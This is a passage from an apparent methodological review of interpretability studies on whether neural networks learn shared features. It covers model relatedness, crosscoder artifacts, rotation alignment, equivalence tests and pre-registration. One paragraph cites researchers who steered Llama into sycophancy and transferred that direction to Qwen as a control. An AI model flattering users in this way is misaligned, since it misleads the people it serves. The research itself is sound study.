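independent observations. This is the effective sample size. For 162 models and r = 0.1, it is 162 / 17.1, or about 9.5. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured r for features, but the result is very sensitive to it:

| Assumed r | Effective number of models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 162 |
| 0.01 | 62 |
| 0.05 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |

If 70 per cent of 162 independent models have some feature, the share in the wider population is probably between 63 and 77 per cent. With only 9.5 independent models, the range is about 41 to 99 per cent. Adding more models of the same sort hardly narrows the range, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.1, a survey of 1,000 models would count as 9.9 independent ones.

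r measures how much finding a feature in one model raises the probability of finding it in another, relative to the feature's frequency in the whole population. This is different from the similarity between the two models' features, and it depends on which population the claim is about. If the claim is only about ImageNet classifiers, their shared training data is part of what defines the population and doesn't reduce the number of independent samples. But all the ImageNet classifiers together may count as only a few observations if the claim is about neural networks in general.

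### How published models are related

Published models can be related because they share training data, an architecture or a tokenizer. One may also have started from another's weights. The survey, for example, includes three large networks twice, once before and once after further training on ImageNet. A model can also learn from another model's outputs. Google trained both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to imitate the predictions of a larger model, so the high similarity that Lan and colleagues found between their feature spaces may partly result from this training. Likewise, the 204 pairs in the retest of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis involve only three families of language models, and the developers of one family, OpenLLaMA, set out to reproduce another.

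Language models' mistakes provide more direct evidence that the models aren't independent than their overall agreement does, because two good models will often agree just by being right. Two models that each answer 60 per cent of four-option questions correctly, and make unrelated mistakes, agree about 22 per cent of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked instead at questions that both models got wrong. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they picked at random among three wrong options.

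Some of this is due to the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. But models with the same developer or architecture made more similar mistakes, which the questions alone can't explain. Larger and more accurate models also made similar mistakes when they had neither in common. Choosing models from different companies is therefore not enough to make them independent. (Correlated mistakes don't reveal the value of r for features, but they make a value near zero hard to defend.)

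### Leaving out relatives

The simplest remedy is to compare each model only with models from other families. When Mahner and colleagues did this for architectural families, the new scores correlated at 0.83 with the original ones, so the ranking doesn't depend mainly on close architectural relatives. But the correlation can stay high even if every score falls, so the average score before and after is also needed. Excluding other ResNets also doesn't exclude transformers trained on the same photographs. A stricter version would leave out every model that shares an architecture, a training set or initial weights with the one being scored, though few models might remain.

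Biologists have long had the same problem with species. All 1,400-plus bat species can fly, but they count as one origin of flight because they inherited their wings from a common ancestor. To test whether two traits go together, biologists can use the differences between closely related species, which arose after the species separated. For language models, one could measure how similarity changes with size within each family and count each family as one observation. The trends that Shi and colleagues measured in four families would then count as four observations, however many models each family contains.

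A more general method estimates how closely each pair of species is related and gives less weight to those with many relatives. Suppose a survey has nine unrelated families of 18 models, with r = 0.5 within each family. The formula counts each family as 1.89 models and the whole survey as 17. A nineteenth member would raise its family's contribution from 1.89 to 1.90, while the first member of a new family would add 1. Researchers with a limited budget should therefore look for models from new families before adding another ResNet.

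The comparison with biology is imperfect because species mostly form a tree, whereas a language model can take its architecture from one predecessor, its data from several and its training targets from another. Developers also often keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't always work out which models are related.

### Changing one thing on purpose

Researchers who train their own networks can decide what those networks share. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trained networks of one type on different photograph collections and compared their weights. The main patterns in the small spatial filters were similar across three collections and appeared even when the training labels were random. For the weights that combine channels (the outputs of different filters), they aligned the networks and measured similarity on a scale whose zero was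 the score for a random rotation and whose top was the score for a resampled copy. These weights were similar beyond the first few layers, though less so than the spatial filters. Because only the collection varied, the result is clear evidence about training data but can't be extended to other architectures.

A balanced design that varies several factors would show more. Suppose a researcher trains every combination of three architectures and three datasets with three seeds, giving 27 networks. Of the 351 pairs, 27 differ only in their seed, 81 share only an architecture, 81 share only a dataset, and 162 share neither. If the pairs that share neither agree almost as well as those that differ only in their seed, that is good evidence of universality across these architectures and datasets. If agreement drops sharply when the dataset changes, the researcher can attribute the drop to the dataset.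 Surveys of published models rarely allow such a clean comparison, because the models differ in many ways at once.

### What retrained copies can't show

Seed suites, sets of models that differ only in their seeds, are the most carefully controlled samples available. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 BERT language models. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the Pythia models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each new seed changes both the initial weights and how the training text is divided into batches, so a difference between two of these runs can't be attributed to either change alone.

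Comparing many runs of the same model makes unusual ones visible. Two of the 50 Pythia runs had sudden jumps in their training error and ended with unusual accuracy. A researcher who had only one of those runs might have mistaken its peculiarities for properties of Pythia models in general. Sellam and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing an *artifact*, meaning one particular trained model, from the *procedure* that produced it, and most published findings about BERT concern a single artifact.

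Retraining can change a network considerably. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of an image classifier from different initial weights and compared the distances between 1,000 test images in each. In the last layer they compared, two copies shared only 44 per cent of the variation in these distances, about as little as networks trained on completely separate images of the same categories. The average positions of the ten categories were much more consistent, at 88 per cent, so the copies differed mainly in how they arranged the images within each category.

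Other networks vary less. A second architecture in the same study kept 71 per cent, and *Visual perception of liquids* reports very similar activity in 100 retrained copies of one network. The liquids study used CKA, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show why one can't assume a single ceiling for all networks.

Ten retrained copies give 45 pairs, but treating those pairs as 45 independent results makes the uncertainty look too small. Sellam and colleagues resample the models as well as the test examples. To do the same for a similarity score, a researcher could draw ten copies at random with replacement, average the scores of all pairs of different copies among them, and repeat this many times. Comparing every copy with the same reference is riskier. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each of nine seeds with seed 0 to measure how often the models gave the same answers,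 and found agreement about halfway between chance and perfect. If seed 0 were unusual, all nine comparisons would be too low.

If all ten copies have a feature, one can be 95 per cent confident that at least 74 per cent of further copies would have it too. If all 25 of 25 copies have it, the figure is 89 per cent. These percentages apply only to copies made by the same procedure. Every copy in a suite has the same architecture, tokenizer and training text, so anything these determine will appear in all of them. The split between letters and digits that Bricken and colleagues traced to a tokenizer could recur with every seed but disappear with a new tokenizer. The MultiBERTs therefore provide 25 samples for a claim about seeds, but only one for a claim about architectures or training data.

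## What a failure to find a match shows

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in 24 of the 25 MultiBERTs. Either the remaining model never learned the feature or the search missed it. A null baseline can't settle this, because it measures how often a method reports matches that don't exist, not how often it misses real ones.

### Five ways to miss a shared feature

Suppose model B has the same French feature as model A. A search for it can still fail for at least five reasons:

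- **B's dictionary didn't learn it.** Autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds often share fewer than half of their features.
- **B's dictionary split or merged it.** There may be separate features for French news and French novels, or one feature for all Romance languages. A narrow feature can also absorb part of a broad one, so that the French feature is inactive on recipes because a feature for French recipes already covers them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, suggests that autoencoders diverge partly because several different absorptions can work about equally well.
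- **B spreads it over several units.** No single neuron then matches, even though a combination of neurons would.
- **It is too rare in the test text.** A feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens on average has a 74 per cent chance of never being active in a sample of 30,000.
- **The coordinates differ.** A comparison of raw directions will then fail for every feature, shared or not.

Training another autoencoder on B helps with the first problem and sometimes the second. It does not help with the last two, which require more text and a fitted alignment.

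### The odds after a failed search

Let s be the method's sensitivity, the probability that it finds a match when B has the feature. Let f be the probability that it reports a match when B doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a failed search changes the odds that the feature is absent as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − f) / (1 − s)

Since f can't be negative, the odds rise by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − s). The table shows this maximum for several sensitivities, and the resulting probability of absence for someone who began at 50 per cent:

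| Sensitivity | Largest factor | Probability of absence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 59% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% |
| 95% | 20 | 95% |

The first row corresponds to the 30 per cent overlap that Paulo and Belrose found between autoencoders on Llama 3 8B. At that sensitivity, failing to find a match provides almost no evidence.

Repeated searches provide less evidence of absence when they tend to miss the same features, as autoencoders do. If eight searches each had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a feature that was present, eight failures would raise the odds of absence by a factor of 17. But in Paulo and Belrose's set of nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others, so eight failures would raise the odds by a factor of only about 1 / 0.35, or 2.9.

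The average sensitivity also hides large differences between features. Gerasimov and colleagues define a stable feature as one that reappears in at least 95 per cent of runs, and an unstable feature as one that reappears in at most 5 per cent. If the same rates held in a second model, failing to find a stable feature could raise the odds that it is absent by a factor of 20 or more, while failing to find an unstable one would raise them by a factor of at most 1.05. A researcher should therefore check how reliably a feature reappears in model A before concluding anything from a failure to find it in model B.

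### One dictionary for two models

Separate dictionaries cause several of these failures, so one remedy is to train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced this method in 2024. For each token, a crosscoder computes one list of feature activities from both models' activations. Each feature has a direction in each model, and the crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations from the shared list and that model's directions. Nobody has to align the coordinates or match two dictionaries afterwards.

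If a feature is useful for only one model, its direction in the other should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions, d_A and d_B:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_B‖ − ‖d_A‖) / max(‖d_A‖, ‖d_B‖))

This is 0 for a feature exclusive to A, ½ for one with equal lengths in both, and 1 for one exclusive to B.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested whether features labelled exclusive to one model really are. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the chat version, which Google made by training the base model further on conversations. Because the two models weren't trained separately, the comparison doesn't test universality, but it shows how a method can produce false differences. A crosscoder with the original training objective labelled 3,176 of its 73,728 features "chat-only",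 meaning Δ was at least 0.9 and the base direction was at most a fifth as long as the chat direction.

The original objective includes an L1 penalty, which charges each feature its activity multiplied by the sum of its two lengths. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this can make a shared feature look exclusive:

- **Complete shrinkage:** The base model uses the feature more weakly than the chat model does. The penalty for keeping a base direction outweighs the small gain in accuracy, so training shrinks that direction to zero. The feature's contribution to the base model then ends up in the reconstruction error.
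- **Latent decoupling:** The crosscoder represents one shared feature as two exclusive ones. A shared feature with an activity of 1 and two directions of length 1 costs 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same activity and length cost 1 each, so the total is the same and the penalty gives no reason to prefer the shared version.

Among the chat-only and base-only features, 109 cross-model pairs had a cosine above 0.9. Raw cosines are meaningful here because the chat model started from the base model's weights. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, however, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, so some of these pairs may reflect a real difference in when the two models use a direction.

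### The corrected counts

To detect false exclusives, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a chat-only feature's activity and chat direction, and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations. It then does the same for the chat model and computes

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the feature is missing from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. To tell the two failures apart, they computed the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it leaves out (the error). A high ratio in the reconstruction points to decoupling, and a high ratio in the error points to shrinkage.

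They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, whose limit on active features discourages decoupling, since splitting a shared feature into two uses up two places instead of one. The table gives the number of features that each crosscoder labelled exclusive to the further-trained model, and how many of those labels were false (a ratio above 0.6):

| Further-trained model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
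|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

At least half of the L1 labels were false in four of the five comparisons, and 49.5 per cent were false in the fifth. Anyone who accepted the labels would have greatly overestimated how many features further training creates.

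The figure of 134 for Gemma isn't the true number of exclusive features either. With BatchTopK, 301 features had both ratios below 0.2, so the cut-off on length must have missed many that passed a strict version of the other test. BatchTopK also favours shared features, because it ranks features by their combined contribution to the two models. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model ranks above an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, more chat-only features appeared, but decoupling also increased.

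A causal test supports the BatchTopK labels. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ, added half of them at a time to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of the response, the half with the higher Δ closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, latent scaling identified the features that mattered for closing this gap, but Δ didn't.

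Even a good crosscoder misses some differences. Over full responses, the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference between the two models as the dictionary did. Minder and colleagues also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new contexts.

Two later studies, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), use BatchTopK to avoid the problems with the L1 penalty. But BatchTopK doesn't always give a clear boundary between shared and exclusive features. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. It finds no clear division into three groups and sets the cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7. On the scale that Minder and colleagues used, a feature at 0.7 still has a direction in the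 other model that is 60 per cent as long as its direction in the first.

### Planted differences and steering

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied crosscoders to models with different architectures. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model, so that a reserved feature can't help reconstruct the other model. Because the researcher chooses the number of these exclusive features, that number can't be used to estimate how much two models differ.

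They first tested the method on artificial activations with 2,048 planted concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. The reserved design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but generally gave more false alarms, including shared concepts labelled exclusive. Every design learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. A crosscoder trained too briefly may therefore make two models look more alike than they are, the opposite of the error Minder and colleagues found.

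For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken added a test that doesn't rely on the crosscoder's labels. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B as follows:

1. Fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's.
2. Use the map to translate a feature's direction into the second model.
3. Steer both models, by adding the original direction to the first model's activations and the translated one to the second's.
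4. Have a language model judge how similar the resulting behaviour is.

Many of the features that a standard crosscoder ranked as most exclusive to one model produced the same behaviour in the other, even though this crosscoder used BatchTopK. The features reserved for one model failed to transfer more often. A poor linear map could also cause a feature to fail to transfer, so a failure is informative only if features known to be shared transfer through the same map.

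Jiralerspong and Bricken found a reserved feature in Qwen that controlled alignment with the views of the Chinese Communist Party. It appeared with all three seeds they tried, and a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared with two of the three. They claim that Llama has no direction that corresponds linearly to the Qwen feature, but they say Llama may still know about the Party's views.

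### A failed transfer that one rotation reversed

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, independent researcher Jordan McCann reports a negative result and then reverses it. McCann trained an autoencoder on one of nine retrained copies of Pythia-70m and applied it unchanged to the others. The score was explained variance, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. The average score for each layer ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 and was negative from the second layer onwards.

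McCann then used a single batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned each copy's activations with the original's. After this rotation, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The first result was therefore evidence only that the copies use different coordinates, not that they had learned different features.

The high scores after rotation don't show that the copies share every feature, either. McCann ran a control on a much smaller model trained to track nested brackets. Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as that model's activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, while real activations from retrained copies scored 0.976 to 0.990 after rotation. Noise has no features to share, so most of the recovered score may only require the activations to spread along the right directions. McCann reports no such baseline for Pythia.

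The activity of individual features is better evidence. McCann ran the same autoencoder on two Pythia copies and correlated each feature's activity in one with its activity in the other. Depending on the layer, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8 per cent to between 15 and 51 per cent. The evidence suggested almost no agreement before rotation and partial agreement after it. Both copies used the same autoencoder, so differences between autoencoder training runs can't explain the remaining gap. Some of it may come from allowing only a rotation, with no stretching.

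Steering would be a further test. McCann recommends rotating steering directions before using them in another copy, but reports results only for unrotated directions.

### Cosines that are too high

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia copy and compared their decoder directions without alignment. In the middle layers, the average best cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. But McCann also argues that the copies' coordinates differ by a rotation that looks uniformly random. If so, the best cosine among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions should be about 0.16.

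McCann explains the conflict by saying that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. This doesn't resolve it, because a decoder has to reconstruct activations in its own model's coordinates. If the second copy's activations are rotated, the directions its decoder learns from them should be rotated too. This holds even if the activations lie in only a few dimensions, since a random rotation would move those dimensions as well.

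Shared starting weights could produce such cosines, and may also explain the high match rates for pruned models. McCann used only 65,536 tokens from each Pythia copy to train and evaluate the autoencoders, so training may not have moved the directions far. But McCann doesn't report how the starting weights were chosen, so the cause isn't established. If this explanation is right, retraining the autoencoders with different seeds should lower the cosines towards 0.16. A quicker test is to check whether matched features have the same index in both dictionaries.

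The claim that the rotation is uniformly random also needs more support, and McCann invites scrutiny of it in a summary of the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*. The main evidence is the rotation's eigenvalues and its distance from the identity rotation, which changes nothing. These describe how far the rotation turns the space but not which directions it turns, so a highly structured rotation could pass both tests. Such structure wouldn't by itself explain the cosines, because the rotation would also have to carry thousands of directions in one dictionary almost exactly onto directions in the other.

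McCann writes that the rotation account would be false if rotation failed to improve reconstruction for a pair of large models. This test is too easy to pass, because when the original score is far below zero, almost any sensible alignment will improve it, even if the models share few features. Beating Gaussian noise with the same covariance would be a harder test.

### Evidence that a feature is absent

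To show that a feature is absent, a researcher needs to know the method's sensitivity. One way to measure it is to plant features by adding artificial directions to both models' activations on chosen tokens, then train the dictionaries as usual and count how often the search finds the match. The planted features should be about as strong and as rare as the feature in question, because a method that finds common features reliably may still miss rare ones. If the method finds all of 59 planted features, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that its sensitivity to such features is above 95 per cent. Natural features that both models are known to share provide a more realistic check, though they are likely to be easier to find.

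Using several methods helps most if they fail for different reasons. Besides matching dictionaries, a researcher could train a linear probe to predict the activity of A's feature from all of B's activations. The probe doesn't need a dictionary for B, and it still works if B splits the feature, spreads it over many neurons or uses different coordinates. But it can succeed even if B never uses the information, so success doesn't prove that the feature is shared. If three methods have sensitivities of 30, 60 and 90 per cent, and none finds a match, the odds that B lacks the feature rise by a factor of up to 1 / (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1), or about 36, provided the methods miss features independently. If the best method misses only features that the other two also miss, the factor is at most 10.

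Steering can add causal evidence. If steering model A with the feature changes its behaviour, the researcher can translate the feature's direction into model B and test whether it has the same effect there. A failure is little evidence that B lacks the feature unless directions known to be shared do transfer. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran a control of this kind for their crosscoder. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder, and translated it into Qwen through the shared features. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way.

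The researcher has to say how small a match counts as absent. A correlation that isn't significantly different from zero doesn't show that there is no match, because almost any correlation is non-significant in a small enough sample. In an equivalence test, the researcher states the smallest match that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a match of that size or larger.

Suppose a researcher chooses 0.1 as the smallest correlation that matters, and observes 0.03 between A's feature and one candidate in B. With 1,500 independent sentences, the upper end of the 90 per cent confidence interval is about 0.07, so the researcher can rule out a correlation of 0.1 at the 5 per cent level. With 100 sentences, the upper end is about 0.19, so the researcher can't rule it out. The correlation would be non-significant in an ordinary significance test in both cases.

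Ruling out every candidate takes more data than ruling out one. With 10,000 candidates and 1,500 sentences, the highest correlation expected by chance is about 0.1. The upper confidence limit, corrected for the number of candidates, is about 0.11 above the observed correlation, so a researcher whose highest observed correlation was 0.1 could rule out any match above roughly 0.21 but not one of 0.15. These figures assume roughly bell-shaped activations. For sparse features, repeatedly resampling the text is a safer way to calculate the interval.

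The same reasoning applies to claims about how many features two models share. Suppose a method finds no match in model B for any of 100 features chosen at random from model A. We can then be 95 per cent confident that it would find matches for fewer than 3 per cent of A's features. But if it detects only 30 per cent of shared features on average, the models could still share up to 10 per cent of A's features.

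## Criteria fixed before the comparison is run

An equivalence test works only if the researcher chooses the smallest degree of similarity that matters before looking at the data. Claims that two networks match also require criteria fixed in advance, because a researcher who picks the threshold, layer, similarity measure or level of description after seeing the scores can often find one combination that makes the networks look alike and another that makes them look different.

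### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time, which tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to respond to the emotional content.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same mistake with a language model. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights and looked at the main directions of variation in each layer. Some of these directions correlated significantly, at the usual 5 per cent level, with whether the review was positive, as expected from so many uncorrected tests.

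A correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations, but it would not remove the finding that a simple classifier trained on the random activations could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance. This is presumably because random weights preserve some information about the words. In a larger test, classifiers beat guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than on 100 copies with random weights.

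The paper sorts such problems into four kinds:

- **Estimation error:** the result changes with the seed, the data or the settings, or lacks a correction for multiple comparisons.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, someone shows that a classifier can read a concept from the activations and concludes that the network computes it.

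Fixing the criteria in advance reduces estimation error because it leaves fewer analyses to pick from. It can also reveal that a measurement doesn't match the claim before anyone has a result to defend. But it can't make a poor explanation fit, or single out one of the 85 working circuits in the tiny "exclusive or" network.

In the recommended workflow, researchers first state the behaviour to explain, the explanations allowed and the measure of error. They then report how well the best explanation fits, whether others fit equally well, how uncertain the result is, which computational nulls it beats (such as untrained networks or randomly rotated activations) and how far the claim extends. These are rules for reporting, and the paper concedes that researchers could still choose a task that favours their preferred explanation, provided they disclose the choice. A reader still can't tell from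 an honest description of one analysis how many others the researcher tried.

### How much the choice of analysis matters

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much a conclusion can vary when the analyst is free to choose the settings. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the indirect object identification circuit using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them returned a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour arises in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involves.

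Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement pointed to early layers and came from 41 per cent of combinations. The next most common pointed to late layers and came from 28 per cent.

Much of this disagreement is about size, since some settings produced circuits of 10 edges and others of 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and ignored everything in the statement except the layers, disagreement fell to 27 per cent. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38 per cent of the time. So the search does find something, but a researcher who wanted a particular answer would have a good chance of finding defensible settings that gave it. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, lowered the original disagreement only from 73 per cent to 59. At least for this model and task, committing to one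 setting in advance therefore does little to constrain the result if the rest are left open.

### Hypotheses that can fail

A detailed plan is of little use if the hypothesis is too vague to fail. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition and striking pictures, and they advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. They show how to strengthen a hypothesis in steps, using neurons that respond selectively to some feature. The same steps work for universality:

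| Strength | Their example, paraphrased | A universality version |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work | Networks learn fundamentally the same things |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist | If features are universal, some should match |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower it | If two networks share a feature, removing it should affect both |
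| Strong | The damage should grow with selectivity, on inputs with that feature; if combinations of neurons matter more, removing those should do more damage | Removing matched features should change the same predictions by similar amounts, and more so than for features matched with an untrained network |

Much of the evidence for universality comes from tests of only the weak version. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal and mechanistic studies now more often state hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. But even the strong version in the table is open to dispute, because it sets no numerical threshold for "similar amounts".

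### Pre-registration in practice

Pre-registration means recording the hypotheses, design and analysis with a time stamp before running the experiments, then reporting every departure from the plan. According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), the practice began with clinical trials. In *Preregistering NLP research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer argued for it in language processing research, preferably with peer review of the plan. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites workshops on the idea held in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

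Interpretability researchers have also begun to fix their criteria in advance and, encouragingly, they report predictions that failed. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of autoencoder features in Gemma, found the reverse of what it had predicted. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists seven results that would have counted decisively against its hypotheses, two of which occurred. In their work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Shi and colleagues predicted that certain retrained image networks would not reliably agree on which inputs are neighbours, but found agreement in all 96 pairs. Mahale wrote two abstracts before the main run, one for each outcome.

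Some registered tests end without a clear answer. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which looks for intermediate results of calculations inside language models, recorded a gain of 6.4 percentage points as unclear because the plan required 8.25. It marked another test as unscorable after a sanity check failed. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), on the evaluation of automated feature descriptions, added its verdicts below the registered rules without editing them. One verdict was that the researchers had found a suspected flaw in the evaluation but had not shown that it distorted the rankings.

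The word "pre-registered" covers records of very different strength. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models, it means only a dated file in the researchers' own repository, as the paper states. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), which tests what networks learn about fluids, goes further in two of its three studies, where the software kept the test data locked until the researchers had committed the plan. Outside interpretability, *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) used a public registry and derived the random seeds of its main experiment partly from a digital fingerprint of the registered plan, so nobody could have tried those seeds beforehand.

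Fixing criteria in advance does not make a test hard to pass. Shi and colleagues registered a rule for deciding whether the overlap between spanning trees mostly repeats neighbour overlap, and later noted that two of the rule's conditions hold almost automatically. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* likewise reports that several of its preset thresholds are trivial to meet within a single model.

A test can also be impossible to pass. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) proposed a criterion for telling whether two models have the same internal structure. The criterion classified the models as distinct in all 36 comparisons between families, but also in all nine comparisons between models that differed only in their random seed, so the first result is not strong evidence against universality. A plan should therefore include cases that the criterion has to accept and cases that it has to reject.

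### A protocol for a feature claim

Suppose a researcher wants to test the claim that most features in the middle layer of Pythia-160m recur when only the seed changes. The plan might look like this (all the numbers, here and in the circuit protocol, are illustrative):

| Decision | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Unit and level | Autoencoder features in layer 6, compared by their activity |
| Models | Ten seeds: four for developing the method, six held out |
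| Set searched | From each held-out model, 200 random features active on at least one token in 10,000; each sought among all 16,384 features of each of the other five models |
| Matching rule | Highest correlation on 10 million tokens, after subtracting what the current token predicts |
| Confirmation | The same pair must correlate at 0.5 or more on 10 million new tokens |
| Baselines | 20 shuffles of the documents, and six untrained copies with their own dictionaries |
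| Ceiling | A second dictionary for each held-out model, with a new seed |
| Causal test | Remove each feature of a pair from its own model; the two changes in the output may differ by at most half the size of the first |
| Universal across seeds | The 95 per cent interval for the normalised match rate lies entirely above 50 per cent |
| Not universal | The interval lies entirely below 50 per cent |
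| Undecided | The interval includes 50 per cent, or the ceiling is below 30 per cent |

Confirming each pair on new text removes a selection effect. The highest of 16,384 correlations is partly due to chance, but the new text gives only one correlation per pair, which chance is as likely to lower as to raise.

Suppose 33 per cent of the features have a confirmed match in the other seeds, 6 per cent in an untrained copy, and 51 per cent in a second dictionary for the same model. The normalised rate is (33 − 6) / (51 − 6), or 60 per cent. If resampling both models and features gives an interval of 53 to 67 per cent, the claim passes, although the raw rate of 33 per cent looked like evidence against it. The result applies only to seeds, and mainly to features that the dictionaries find reliably.

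The required correlation of 0.5 is arbitrary. Suppose the normalised rate would have been 78 per cent with a cut-off of 0.3 and 41 per cent with a cut-off of 0.7. A researcher free to choose the cut-off afterwards could have reported either verdict. The researcher should therefore publish the rate at every cut-off but base the verdict on the one fixed in advance. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, recommend something similar for brain scans: highlight the regions that pass the threshold and show the others faded.

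The curve also shows whether the arbitrary choice of threshold mattered. *The Key Handoff* (2026) sorts language model layers by how they retrieve information, using thresholds fixed beforehand. When the researchers tried a range of other thresholds, at most 4 of one model's 52 layers changed category.

The limit in the causal test comes from *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, which set it before comparing dictionaries trained on the same layer of an image model. Between 12 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None of the 3,200 control pairs in each setting passed when the second dictionary kept random directions. A looser limit raised the lowest pass rate to 16 per cent and the highest to 75 per cent, while a stricter one lowered them to 7.5 and 61 per cent. The order of the settings by pass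 rate did not change.

If as few as 12 per cent of matches pass the test within a single network, a low pass rate between two networks means little by itself. The plan should compare that rate with the pass rate for two dictionaries trained on the same model, and might require it to be at least half as high. If the features match but the pass rate is too low by this standard, the researcher can claim that the models represent the same things, but not that they use them in the same way.

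The shuffles take little compute, which answers a more practical objection. The researcher can save the activations and reuse them for every shuffle, because 20 million tokens from this layer take up only about 31 gigabytes per model. If the real match rate beats all 20 shuffles, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Twenty shuffles are enough only for the overall rate, though. If the researcher tested each of the 1,200 features separately in this way, about 57 would pass by chance.

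*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several other nulls need at most one extra run of the model. That is true for methods that work directly on activations, but here each untrained network also needs its own dictionary. This plan requires 18 dictionaries for the main test: two for each held-out model and one for each untrained copy. Using two untrained copies instead of six would remove four dictionaries but make the baseline less certain. Dropping that baseline would remove all six, but would leave open whether the matches depend on training.

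### A protocol for a circuit claim

In small models, an earlier head gives the induction head a record of each token's predecessor, whereas in GPT-2 it may pass on positions instead. Suppose the claim is that at least 80 per cent of language model families use the route with records:

| Decision | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Unit and level | A two-step path between heads; the steps must be the same, but the heads' positions may differ |
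| Models | One model with 100 million to 2 billion parameters from each of 20 families: four for development, 16 held out |
| Set searched | Every pair of heads in different layers |
| Matching rule | The earlier head gives the preceding token at least 40 per cent of its attention; the later head scores at least 0.3 for prefix matching, with repeats of varying length |
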